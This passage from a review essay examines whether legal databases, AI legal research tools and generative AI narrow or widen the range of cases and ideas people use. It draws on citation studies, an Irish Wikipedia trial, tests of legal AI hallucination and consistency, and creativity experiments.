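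The second prediction follows from the loss of those labels. Lawyers want to find cases that help their clients, and people tend to overrate evidence for what they already hope is true. A key number could check this tendency by showing lawyers that an unhelpful case was about exactly their point, or that a helpful-looking one belonged to another subject. Without it, they have only the text, which they can more easily read the way they want. A database may also put a forgotten decision that no court has followed on the first page of results, where only its date suggests that it is a poor authority.

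The choice of legal theory can decide a case. Kuh's example is the US federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect in 1987. They survived challenges based on the separation of powers, the ban on double jeopardy and a defendant's right to testify. In 2005, the Supreme Court finally ruled that making them mandatory infringed the right to a jury trial.

Both predictions were inferences from laboratory experiments, and nobody had tested them on lawyers. They also assume that database users search in different ways. Kuh's opening example points to a different danger, that researchers who rely on the same database may make correlated errors. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty for child rape, and neither the lawyers nor the justices noticed that US military law allowed it. A blogger pointed this out days later. Kuh suggests that this may have happened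 because researchers had come to depend on a database called "All Federal Cases", which left out military cases. The explanation is uncertain, however, because they missed a statute and an executive order, which might not have turned up in any collection of cases.

### Twenty students and a frightened tenant

For *Accessing Law* (2014), Krieger and Kuh recorded twenty second- and third-year law students at Hofstra University as they researched the same legal problem. Ten could use only books, and ten could use only electronic sources, starting from Westlaw or LexisNexis. In the problem, set in New York, a woman who has just renewed her lease learns that her new neighbour is a convicted rapist. Her landlord says he can't break the man's lease, and she wants to know her options. Krieger and Kuh chose a problem that no single precedent settles so that the students would have to explore. Each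 student received $30, worked for up to 80 minutes while thinking aloud, and summed up their conclusions at the end.

Krieger and Kuh sorted the searches by how the students had framed them. They counted "warranty of habitability", a landlord's duty to provide a home fit to live in, as a search by legal concept, and "rapist and lease" as a search by facts. They also sorted the concepts into five areas of law. The last three rows of the table are calculations from their counts, using the effective number introduced earlier to measure spread.

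| | Print group | Electronic group |
|---|---|---|
| All searches | 52 | 158 |
| Searches by legal concept | 32 (62%) | 34 (22%) |
| Searches by facts | 5 (10%) | 101 (64%) |
| Searches of a particular legal source | 15 (29%) | 23 (15%) |
| Areas of law searched, average per student | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Areas of law searched, effective number for the group | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Areas of law in the conclusions, effective number for the group | 3.6 | 3.5 |

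The electronic group searched for legal concepts about as often as the print group did, but it also ran 96 more searches by facts, so concepts made up a smaller percentage of its searches. Trying another phrase in a database takes only seconds. One student half remembered the warranty of habitability, typed "habituality", and ran ten searches in about seven minutes, most of them combinations of words such as "evict", "tenant" and "felon". A printed index might have shown her the word she was looking for.

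When the print group did search by concept, 27 of its 32 searches were about landlord and tenant law and the other five were about the rules for sex offenders. The electronic group ran 17 searches on landlord and tenant law, seven on tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), five on sex-offender rules, four on contract and one on constitutional law. These counts give effective numbers of 1.5 and 3.7. The average student in each group searched 1.4 areas of law, so individual range was the same. The electronic group covered more ground because its members chose different areas from one another, which is what Kuh had predicted. (The published counts contain a small inconsistency, since they credit one constitutional search to two students, but correcting it would lower the electronic group's average only to 1.3.)

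The difference disappeared in the students' conclusions, where the spread across areas of law was almost the same in both groups. All ten print students and seven in the electronic group mentioned landlord and tenant law. For sex-offender rules the numbers were six and two, for tort three and five, for contract law one and none, and for constitutional law one and two. The print students mentioned more areas each, 2.1 on average against 1.6. This may have to do with what they read. Secondary sources, such as legal encyclopedias and treatises, made up 88% of the sources the print group opened and 22% of those the electronic group opened. Court decisions made up 2% and 60%. A reader who starts with a chapter on tenants' rights will probably come across several areas of law without searching for them by name.

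Some of the electronic group's variety was also of doubtful value. Courts have often considered whether a landlord is liable for negligence when an outsider injures a tenant. Krieger and Kuh report that some students came across these cases and were sidetracked by them, although the client had not been injured and mainly wanted to know about her lease. Counting legal theories would make this look like a wider range.

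The study is too small to establish much about lawyers. Only three students searched for tort law, all in the electronic group, which would happen by chance about one time in ten. Krieger and Kuh did not assign students at random, because only volunteers with some experience of legal research in books could join the print group. Even so, nearly half of that group said they would rather use a computer, and one complained, "I need the damn Internet." Experienced lawyers in a good library might have worked differently. The study also used a single problem from one area of law, so the results cannot show how much of the difference came from the problem. Krieger and Kuh present the study as preliminary and say that limited resources kept them from testing Kuh's predictions directly.

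### What changed in answers and citations

In 2005, according to Krieger and Kuh, the law librarian Lee Peoples compared how accurately 28 students on an advanced legal research course answered questions using a print digest, a word search and KeySearch, which brings key numbers into the database. For half the questions the students had to find a rule, such as whether a state may ban offensive symbols on car number plates, and for the other half they had to find a case with facts similar to those given, such as the theft of rare coins from a hotel safe.

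The students did slightly better on abstract rules with a word search, although critics of databases had expected word searches to do badly on them. They did slightly better on facts with the print digest. Overall, they got more answers right in print, but they felt more confident with word searches and became confident sooner. This fits the warning in the previous section that users of a convenient tool may overestimate how much they have seen. The experiment can't show whether the range of what students found changed, because each question had one correct case, so students who answered everything correctly would all have produced the same list.

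Easier access apparently did little to change the citation habits measured in two studies. Paul Hellyer, also writing in 2005, examined 180 California Supreme Court opinions from before and after databases arrived. According to Kuh's summary, the court did not start to cite more cases, more recent cases, more cases from other states or more secondary sources. Lowe and Wallace, in a study that Krieger and Kuh mention, found that law reviews did not cite older articles more often after the full text went online. But Hellyer measured one court's typical opinion, and a court could cite the same number of cases per opinion while drawing on a larger or smaller pool of cases overall.

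Casey Fronk's 2010 study of the federal appeals courts comes closer to measuring collective range, and it suggests narrowing. Fronk looked at string citations, in which a judge lists several cases in a row to support one point. Krieger and Kuh report his conclusion that electronic research had caused a statistically significant fall in the number of unique cases in these strings. This is surprising, because databases make it easy to compile long and varied lists. Berring had complained in 1994 that lawyers were stringing together "great gobs of cases". Fronk's finding and Berring's complaint could both be true if judges and lawyers kept citing the same popular cases. However, string citations are only one part of an opinion and often support undisputed points. Much else changed in the courts over the same decades, so a comparison over time is weak evidence that databases caused the fall.

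Databases clearly widened the supply of cases. Since the 1960s, federal appeals courts had left many of their decisions out of the printed reports, partly to save shelf space and research costs. In practice, only the parties and frequent litigants who could collect these decisions, such as the government, had access to them. Once databases carried them, lawyers began to rely on them, often against the courts' rules. The federal courts eventually adopted a rule that allows lawyers to cite them.

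Kuh's account of the debate over that rule also shows why more sources are not always better. Lawyers said they turned to unpublished decisions to fill gaps in the precedents. Several judges replied that many lawyers cited worthless ones, and Judge Diane Wood feared that the valuable decisions would get lost among the rest. The judges' complaint resembles Kuh's prediction about weak arguments, but the judges had an interest in shorter briefs, and nobody counted the weak arguments before and after.

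### Whether lawyers and judges found the same cases

If the printed index led everyone to the same cases, the lawyers and judges in a dispute should have agreed more about which cases mattered when they all used it. This agreement is measured by *citation stickiness*, the share of the cases cited in a court's opinion that at least one party had cited in its brief (the written argument each side files).

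*Citation Stickiness* (Bennardo and Chew, 2019) introduced the measure with a study of 325 federal appeals court decisions. The opinions cited 7,552 cases, more than half of which appeared in neither side's brief. The rate varied greatly between appeals. In one, the parties had mentioned two of the 33 cases the judges cited. In another, all eleven cited cases came from the briefs. Bennardo and Chew had expected more overlap, since the parties in an adversarial system are supposed to bring the relevant law to the court.

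*Citation Stickiness, Computer-Assisted Legal Research, and the Universe of Thinkable Thoughts* (Kirschenfeld and Chew, 2021) then used the measure to compare the print and digital periods, taking appeals that one federal court, the Fourth Circuit, decided in 1957, 1987 and 2017. Stickiness was significantly lower in 1957 than in either later year. Lawyers and judges agreed less about which cases were relevant when they depended on print, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the thinkable-thoughts thesis. It also goes against Kuh's expectation that two people researching the same question will diverge more in a database than in print.

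Older figures also suggest that courts and parties often cited different authorities in the print period. Bennardo and Chew describe a report from around 1950 by the chief justice of New Jersey, who had asked court staff to compare a year's opinions with the briefs. The staff found that 82% of the state supreme court's opinions cited at least one New Jersey case that the parties had missed. In the early 1970s, Thomas Marvell studied 112 cases in the supreme court of an unnamed northern state. A little under half of the authorities in the opinions had come up in the parties' briefs or oral arguments. In a smaller sample from a federal appeals court, 55% had.

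Marvell's figures are close to the 49% that Kirschenfeld and Chew give for the 325 federal decisions from 2017. The studies cover different courts, and Marvell counted all legal authorities, not just cases. Still, if agreement had already reached about half when nearly everyone worked from books, databases may not be the main reason it was higher in 1987 than in 1957. Several law clerks told Marvell in interviews that they hardly used the briefs, or used them only as a starting point, which suggests that stickiness also depends partly on how much research a court's staff chooses to do.

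Stickiness also depends on the length of the briefs. Suppose 40 cases are relevant to an appeal and the judge cites ten of them. If the parties cite ten of the 40 at random, they will match a quarter of the judge's citations on average. If they cite 20, they will match half, even though nobody has changed their mind about which cases are relevant. Berring noted in 1994 that briefs kept getting longer as databases made cases easier to find. The added length alone could have raised stickiness.

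The most important limitation for the question of narrowing is that stickiness compares people working on the same dispute. It does not measure collective range, which depends on how disputes differ from one another. Two courts could each decide 100 appeals and cite ten cases in every opinion, all of which the parties had also cited. Stickiness would be 100% in both. But if no case came up in more than one appeal in the first court, and every opinion in the second cited the same ten, the first court would have cited 1,000 different cases and the second only ten. Kirschenfeld and Chew's result therefore weakens the claim that the index made lawyers and judges think alike, but it does not show whether the profession as a whole used more of the law in 1957 or in 2017.

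### Six databases and the same search

The designers of a legal database make choices that affect what lawyers see, even though lawyers don't have to follow key numbers. Mart describes some of these choices in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*. Designers decide whether a search for five words can return cases that contain only four of them, and whether the system adds synonyms, treats different forms of a word as the same, or recognises certain legal phrases. Companies keep most of these rules secret. A lawyer can look up where a digest editor filed a case and disagree, but can't easily find out why a search engine ranked a case fortieth.

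Mart, a law librarian, ran the same searches in six legal databases (Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext). She limited the searches by jurisdiction so that each system searched a similar set of cases. On average, 40% of the cases in the top ten results appeared in only one database, and about 7% appeared in all six.

The low overlap means that lawyers who use different databases will collectively see more cases than if they all used the same one, even if they all type the same words. Some of the extra cases will be irrelevant, however, because only about 67% of Westlaw's results, 57% of Lexis's and 40% of those from each of the four newer databases were relevant. Mart ran the same searches in every database, but lawyers word their own, so her test doesn't show how much the cases they find overlap. She recommends searching in more than one database.

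### Why search is an imperfect guide to AI assistants

Databases gave lawyers access to decisions they could hardly have found before. The evidence on citations is mixed, with little change in California, fewer distinct cases in federal string citations, and more agreement between parties and judges in the Fourth Circuit. None of these studies counted the different legal theories or cases that a whole bar used on comparable disputes before and after the change, so we can't tell whether the profession's collective range grew or shrank. The Hofstra students searched in very different ways with the two tools, but their conclusions differed much less, which is a reason to doubt that a change in how people search will also change what they conclude.

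AI assistants may also resemble the digest more than the database. A search engine returns a list of cases, and the lawyer must work out what each one means. An assistant can suggest the legal theory, choose the cases and explain what each one stands for before the lawyer has read any of them, much as West's editors did with topics and headnotes. If Kuh is right that shared labels made print researchers think more alike, a widely used assistant that gives everyone similar explanations could bring that influence back. Its explanations would probably vary more than a printed index, because they depend on the question. The effect of a ready-made summary on what courts cite is easier to test than the effect of an entire index, and researchers have tested it in a randomised trial with Wikipedia articles about Irish cases.

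## Online summaries and AI tools in courts and law practice

In *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges cite cases more often after Wikipedia articles about them appear. When the trial began in 2019, Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles about Irish court cases, so the researchers could add many more. Law students and staff at Maynooth University wrote summaries of 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions. The researchers paired decisions from the same year and area of law that had similar citation records, then published one randomly chosen summary from each pair and kept the other 77 offline.

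Nearly all the judgments were already free to read on the courts' website, so the articles made them more convenient to use but not more accessible. A judge, assistant or lawyer who searched online for a case by name would now often see a summary near the top of the results. Eleven articles went online in 2019 and the other 66 in May 2020. The citation count ended in December 2020, so it covers only about seven months for most of the articles.

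The table shows the change in citations for the published group minus the change for the unpublished group. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the articles had no effect.

| Citations counted | Extra citations per case per month | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All three courts | +0.122 | 0.07 |
| High Court | +0.129 | below 0.001 |
| Court of Appeal | −0.003 | 0.89 |
| Supreme Court | −0.005 | 0.93 |
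| High Court, supporting the judge's conclusion | +0.017 | 0.04 |
| High Court, neutral | +0.108 | below 0.001 |
| High Court, distinguishing the case | +0.001 | 0.11 |

Across all three courts, a Wikipedia article raised citations by 23% over the previous year's average of 0.52 per month. MIT CSAIL's earlier announcement, *How Wikipedia influences judicial behavior*, called the rise statistically significant, but the published p-value of 0.07 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for the High Court is much stronger. Citations there rose by 66%, or about ten a month across the 77 cases, and the result held when the researchers left out any one pair.

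The High Court hears most of its cases for the first time and has the heaviest workload. It had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, while the two appeal courts had one for every 26. Thompson and colleagues suggest that time pressure makes quick summaries more tempting. This is plausible, but the trial did not vary anyone's workload, and the courts differ in other ways.

Citations that supported the judge's conclusion rose by 85%, while those that distinguished a case, meaning the judge explained why it did not apply, hardly changed. Thompson and colleagues take this as a sign that judges or their staff used the articles while writing. They reason that if only the lawyers had used them, the two sides should have brought in summarised cases both for and against the eventual result. This inference is fairly weak because the 154 cases had about seven supporting citations for every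 distinguishing one, so an equal percentage rise in both would still have added far more supporting ones. More than four-fifths of the extra citations were also neutral, describing the general law without using the case as support.

The wording of the judgments provides separate evidence. The students had written summaries for both groups of cases, so the researchers could check whether judgments that cited a case resembled its summary more closely once the summary was online. They compared word frequencies, giving less weight to common words, and found a small increase in similarity for the published group. The increase remained when they removed direct quotations from the summaries, which suggests that the similarity came partly from the students' own explanations and not just the court's words. However, the p-values without quotations ranged from 0.035 to 0.137, depending on the analysis.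 The researchers did not have the lawyers' briefs, so they could not tell whether the wording came from the judges' own reading or through the lawyers.

### Which cases get a summary

The trial shows that convenience alone can lead judges to cite a case more often. A random draw decided which summaries went online, so the cases with online summaries were no better as law than those without. The trial doesn't show whether judges cited the summarised cases instead of others or in addition to them. The two cases in each pair concerned different topics, so a judge would rarely have had to choose between them.

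The effect on collective range depends on which cases get summaries. Suppose five cases on similar points receive 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 citations a year, and a summary raises a case's citations by 66%, as in the High Court. The effective number of cases starts at 4.0. It stays there if all five get summaries, falls to 3.5 if only the two most-cited do, and rises to 4.4 if only the two least-cited do.

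Volunteers probably write about famous cases first. Thompson and colleagues chose Ireland partly because many US Supreme Court cases already had articles, so an American trial would have had to use less influential ones. An AI system could summarise every case at little cost, and Thompson and colleagues note that the legal database vLex had begun using language models to write summaries. If every case has an equally good summary, the summaries will no longer draw more attention to some cases than to others, but the software that selects which cases to show still may.

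### How an AI legal research tool selects cases

A typical AI legal research tool first searches a database for passages related to the user's question. It looks for matching words, or for passages whose embedding vectors are close to the question's. It then ranks the passages and gives the top few to a language model, which writes an answer and cites some of them. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation.

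A search of case law could favour a well-known case because later judgments quote it and restate its rule, so the database contains many passages that lead to it. A forgotten decision that applied the same rule in unusual words may appear only once. If the ranking also counts citations, it could add to the well-known case's advantage, since frequently cited cases would appear first and then be cited even more.

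The model never receives passages that rank below the cut-off. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) tested a tool that retrieved five sections of state labour law for each question. The model rated the top-ranked section the most relevant almost half the time, and rated none of the five relevant almost a fifth of the time. The top-ranked section may often have been the most relevant, but a useful section ranked sixth could not have influenced the answer. An ordinary search engine also ranks cases, but a lawyer using one can scroll down to the lower-ranked results.

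In the last step, the model chooses which retrieved cases to mention and how to describe them. Its training could lead it to favour cases that are named often in legal writing. Language models seem to have a similar preference in academic references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the real papers they cited were disproportionately popular.

None of these steps has to favour famous cases. A vendor could rank cases by how similar their facts are, or reserve places in the answer for less-cited decisions. Searching by meaning can also find sources a lawyer would not have thought to look for.

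### Better answers about famous cases

Early models gave more accurate answers about prominent cases. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and put more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The queries ranged from easy ones, such as which court had decided a case, to harder ones, such as whether two decisions agreed. The models had no database to search, so the results reflect what they had learned in training, not retrieval or ranking.

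On questions with a checkable answer, the models gave false answers 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2) of the time. They made the fewest mistakes about the Supreme Court and the most about the district courts, where federal cases usually begin. Dahl and colleagues also ranked Supreme Court cases by their position in the citation network. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply for cases in roughly the top tenth. Errors were more common for the oldest and newest Supreme Court cases than for those from 1953 to 1969.

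But prominence doesn't explain everything. Among the federal appeals courts, the models did well on the circuits that include New York and California, but worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. When asked who had written an opinion, the models named a few justices too often. Llama 2 named Justice Story too often and PaLM 2 named Justice McLean, so some of their errors would have differed.

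Dahl and colleagues warned of a legal monoculture, in which many tools built on the same models would give users a "falsely homogenous sense of the legal landscape". Their experiment makes this plausible but didn't test it directly, because they asked the models about specific cases instead of asking which cases a lawyer should use. A model that describes an obscure case badly can still cite it when a database supplies the text. The four models they tested are also long out of date.

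### What tests of newer tools found

Adding a database reduced errors but did not remove them. *Hallucination-Free* (2025) found that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of test questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the rate of false citations did not fall steadily across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that the number of invented citations in court filings is still growing. A simple count of distinct cases would therefore overstate the range of sources, because it would treat every invented case as a new source.

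Legal AI tools don't always cite the same authorities. LawNext's *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) describes how three law librarians put three questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and vLex's Vincent AI in early 2025. All three tools correctly answered a question about an appeal deadline. Lexis and Westlaw cited substantially the same authorities, but Vincent cited different cases.

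Their question about a new California law on leave after reproductive loss produced more disagreement. Lexis and Westlaw found no explicit right for employees to sue. Vincent concluded that employees could sue, relying partly on a regulation that the other two had missed. One of the librarians, Mark Gediman, said that he "wouldn't have found this on my own", though he did not say which answer was right. This is a good example of a tool widening what an experienced researcher sees. Three questions can't show how often that happens, but the results suggest that using more than one product helps, as Mart found with ordinary legal databases.

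The same system can also give different answers to the same question. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 each repeated legal tasks 1,000 times, with settings meant to minimise variation. The models were consistent at least 97% of the time on multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge, but every model was consistent less than 26% of the time when it had to find and cite authorities for complex problems.

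*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reported more overlap in an easier task, where the model had to read judgments but not search for cases. The model extracted the legal issues from the same set of judgments twice. The two runs identified 98 different issues between them, and 63 appeared in both. A lawyer who relied on one run would still have missed 15 or 20 of the issues, depending on the run.

Such variation does not rule out a monoculture, because the different cases that lawyers often get for the same question can all come from the same small pool. If a tool picked three cases at random from the same eight every time, two lawyers would get the same three only once in 56 attempts, but no lawyer would ever get a ninth case from it. A test of range has to count the distinct cases across many answers and compare them with the cases that lawyers find without the tool.

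Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, found both random variation and a shared tendency in the models' answers. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win in 500 federal appeals that had split the judges two to one, repeating the question 20 times per case for each model. Claude changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini on 50.4%. But any two of the models agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, while each agreed with the court only 46% to 54% of the time.

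The models may tend to favor the same side because their training was similar, or because a fourth model, o1, had condensed each case into five paragraphs, which could have tilted all three toward one side. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested which side the models picked as the winner, not which authorities they chose. The closest evidence on authorities comes from academic writing. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), leading models chose the same papers about twice as often as chance would predict, but their choices overlapped with those of human experts no more than by chance.

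Experiments with lawyers and law students have mostly measured speed and quality. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which 59 law students worked much faster with GPT-4 while the quality of their drafting changed little. In another study, with 206 students, AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% without a measured loss of quality. These results don't show whether people with AI raise more legal issues or fewer. A student could finish sooner because the assistant supplied a good argument, and never look for less obvious ones.

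Vals AI (2025), which compares AI products with lawyers, comes a little closer to measuring range. One task was to survey the law in all 50 states. A product called Alexi gave an incomplete summary from a secondary source, without looking for each state's own law. ChatGPT and the lawyers gave substantively complete answers, though without authoritative sources. This tests how much one answer covers but not how much answers differ from each other, since complete answers could all cite the same cases.

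No published study appears to have measured whether court citations have become more or less concentrated since AI tools spread. The effect could be small even if the tools strongly favour famous cases, because many people don't use them for legal research. In the survey of US federal judges discussed earlier, 30% of respondents had used AI for this purpose (*From Process to Evidence*, 2026). A reader commenting on Slaw's *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column about AI in judgment writing, proposed tracking the diversity of citations from year to year, and courts publish enough judgments to do this.

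### Opposing lawyers and judges

Unlike most research, a lawsuit has a safeguard against narrowing, because someone is paid to find what the other side missed. A landlord's lawyer will ask for cases that enforce the lease, and a tenant's lawyer will ask for cases that excuse a breach. Even if both use the same tool, their questions should lead to different cases.

However, lawyers researching opposite sides of a case don't always get opposing answers. Slaw cites a study in which ChatGPT wrote over 140,000 legal memos about whether to prosecute. It tended to recommend prosecution even when the prompt took the defence's perspective or the evidence was minimal. A defence lawyer who relied on such a tool would challenge the prosecution less than the adversarial system requires. Lawyers on both sides can also miss something that isn't in the database they share, as may have happened in *Kennedy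 v. Louisiana*.

The judge's own research is a further check. Bennardo and Chew found that judges often cite cases that neither side raised. If the judge starts using the same tool as the parties, that research becomes less independent of theirs, though it would still add something if the judge also searched in other ways.

Many cases have no opposing lawyer. In a default judgment, the court usually rules for the party who sued because the other party never responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports a randomised trial in which an AI tool made people faster and more accurate at reviewing such cases in debt collection. Here, even a tool that gives every reviewer the same checklist could help them notice points that nobody would otherwise have raised.

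### Precedent and the value of consistency

Precedent can make a case's early advantage last. When a judge cites a case, lawyers who read the new judgment come across it, and a search engine may rank it higher. The Irish trial was too short to show whether this happened. Appeal courts may interrupt the process, and those in the trial showed no sign of being influenced. However, they review only the decisions that someone appeals.

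A system of precedent requires some concentration of citations. Lower courts in Ireland must follow the Supreme Court, so judgments on the same point should often cite the same leading case. If two tenants with identical facts get different results because their lawyers found different precedents, that variety makes the law less fair. Before they sign a lease, people also need to be able to predict how a court will apply a rule.

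AI might improve this kind of consistency. *Judge AI* (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to human judges. The judges were swayed by a sympathetic defendant and paid less attention to precedent than law students did. Much like the students, GPT-4o followed the law more closely than the judges did. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up, reports that other leading models did the same. Whether this makes them better judges is disputed, because an experienced judge may have good reasons to depart from a rule that produces an unjust result.

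*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) argues that Kleinberg and Raghavan's result about monoculture applies to courts. The analogy is imperfect because judges can cite the same precedent, unlike firms, which can't hire the same candidate. The greater danger for courts is that a shared tool misstates a precedent and many judges repeat the error before anyone notices.

The legal scholar Jon Khan argues that Canadian law would benefit from more standardised written reasons. According to the Slaw column that cites his dissertation, some conformity is good, but it should come from judges' deliberate choices and not from a model's defaults. Courts can value consistent decisions and still want varied arguments, because judges hear the arguments before they decide. If every defence lawyer's AI assistant had suggested only the grounds that failed in the challenges to the US sentencing guidelines,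 the courts would have kept treating similar cases alike under a rule that violated the constitution.

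## Experiments with people who use AI to generate ideas

Experiments on brainstorming and story writing measure whether people who use AI come up with similar ideas, while studies of lawyers have mostly measured how fast and how well they work with AI. Researchers typically give everyone the same kind of task and randomly choose who gets AI help. Raters who don't know who had help then score each idea or story, and the researchers calculate how similar the outputs within each group are, usually from embedding distances.

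Random assignment lets these experiments test whether AI causes people's ideas to become more alike. Outside the laboratory, people who choose to use AI may be less experienced than those who don't, or may work on more fashionable problems, and either difference could make their ideas more alike whatever the software does. Assigning people at random balances such differences between the groups, apart from chance. If the groups then differ in similarity by more than chance would produce, the AI help must be the reason. The result still depends on what the people without AI do instead, such as working alone, searching the web or looking at other people's ideas. AI could narrow the range of ideas compared with one of these and widen it compared with another.

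### Stories that were better but more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. The table shows how the two groups with AI differed from the group that worked alone.

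| | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (suitability for readers and publishers) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a 100-point scale | +0.9 points | +0.7 points |
| Similarity to an AI story idea | +5.2% | +5.0% |

The rise is less than one point, but that is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range in similarity scores among writers who worked alone. It may have happened because writers stayed fairly close to the idea GPT-4 gave them, as the last row suggests. Offering writers up to five ideas did little to prevent this, perhaps because they asked for only 2.55 on average.

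The gains in quality went mainly to the less creative writers. Before starting, everyone took a quick creativity test that involved listing ten words as different in meaning as possible. Among low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and ratings of how well the story was written by up to 26.6%. The highest scorers wrote equally good stories with and without AI, yet they asked for its ideas as often as the others did. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI but the stories as a whole are less varied.

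### One person's range and the group's

Each writer produced only one story, so the experiment could not measure individual range. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) measured both kinds of range by asking each person for as many ideas as possible. The researchers recruited 36 people and analysed results from 33. Participants had eight minutes for each of four prompts, such as how to make a stuffed toy more fun or what would happen if gravity became very weak. They answered two prompts with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and two with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down".

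With ChatGPT, the average participant had about 15% more ideas, and these fell into 27% more categories. Each person's ideas differed from one another about as much as they did with the cards. But the average distance between an idea and the centre of everyone's ideas fell from 0.28 to 0.24. This resembles the hypothetical case of the ten researchers, where each considers more approaches but the group's approaches overlap.

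Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gave similar ideas to different people but did not make individuals fixate on one kind of idea. Participants could notice repetition in their own lists and ask for something else. One complained, "When I want more, I want different more." But participants could not see that other people's lists contained the same ideas.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. The sample was small, and the p-value for the group difference was 0.038. With ChatGPT, participants averaged 0.74 ideas that nobody else had, and with the cards they averaged 0.97. Chance could explain that gap, so the group may have converged on common ideas without losing many unusual ones. The cards are also designed to provoke unusual thoughts, so part of the difference may come from the cards widening the range of ideas rather than ChatGPT narrowing it.

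### Nine toys with the same name

*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed experiments in which Lee and Chung randomly assigned people to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. Each participant submitted one idea. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to *New in Nature*, a summary from the researchers' own Mack Institute, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared concepts with other ideas in the group. Nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". HR Dive reports that all the ideas people had without AI were unique, and that ChatGPT users produced a narrower set of ideas across five experiments.

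The 94% figure is a poor guide to how much overlap to expect elsewhere, because the share of ideas with a match grows with the size of the group. If each pair of ideas independently has a 1% chance of matching, an idea has about a 9% chance of matching at least one other in a group of 10 and an 86% chance in a group of 200. The toy task probably also makes matches more likely, since almost everyone associates a brick with building and a fan with wind, and a language model would produce the same associations.

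Axios' *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap* (2025) reports that the participants with the most unique concepts combined their own ideas with web searches. This result is more useful for lawyers and scientists, many of whom would search the web if they had no assistant. Searching the web did not make people's ideas alike in the way that asking ChatGPT did. Unlike a search engine, ChatGPT returns a complete idea for a toy, sometimes with a name.

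### When AI ideas made people's ideas more varied

The largest of these experiments found the opposite effect. For *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues collected 3,414 creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe, from 844 volunteers. Before answering, each participant ranked example ideas by creativity. In the control group, the examples were the six most recent answers from earlier participants. In the other groups, ChatGPT-3.5 had written a few or many of the examples, and some of these groups saw the AI ideas labelled as such. Each new answer then became an example for the next participants in the same group, in chains of 20 people.

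Participants who saw many AI ideas gave more varied answers than the control group. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two groups do not differ. It was 0.31 for labeled AI ideas and 0.26 for unlabeled ones. When participants saw only a few AI ideas, the effect appeared only if the ideas were unlabeled, and it was much smaller (0.11). The answers were no more original when rated with a language model that earlier researchers had trained to imitate human ratings.

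These results probably conflict with those of the other experiments mainly because the control groups differed. Doshi and Hauser compared AI help with a blank page, while Ashkinaze and colleagues compared AI examples with examples from other people. Those human examples also narrowed the range of ideas. In the control group, the typical distance between answers fell by 0.39 points per turn on a 100-point scale, or about seven points over a chain, as people picked up each other's ideas. The decline stopped in the groups with many AI examples because ChatGPT's ideas came from outside the chain and interrupted the copying.

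Participants also used AI differently. They saw ChatGPT's ideas among other people's and then had to think of their own, rather than asking ChatGPT for an answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that AI ideas may widen a group's range of ideas when people only see them, but may narrow it when people work directly with an AI system.

Experts who avoid AI are in some ways more like this control group than like people working from scratch, since they already share much of their reading. An assistant that brought in ideas from elsewhere could interrupt their convergence too. However, the control group saw only six ideas at a time, all about the same shoe or tyre, whereas a scientist can draw on a large literature. Scientists also tend to ask an assistant about their problem directly, and that kind of use narrowed the range of ideas in the other experiments.

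### What the experiments show on average

The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of many experiments. It found that work done with AI help was somewhat more creative than work done without it (g = 0.27), but that the ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.86). Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, −0.86 means that about 80% of the outputs people produce alone are more distinctive than the average output with AI. If AI had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

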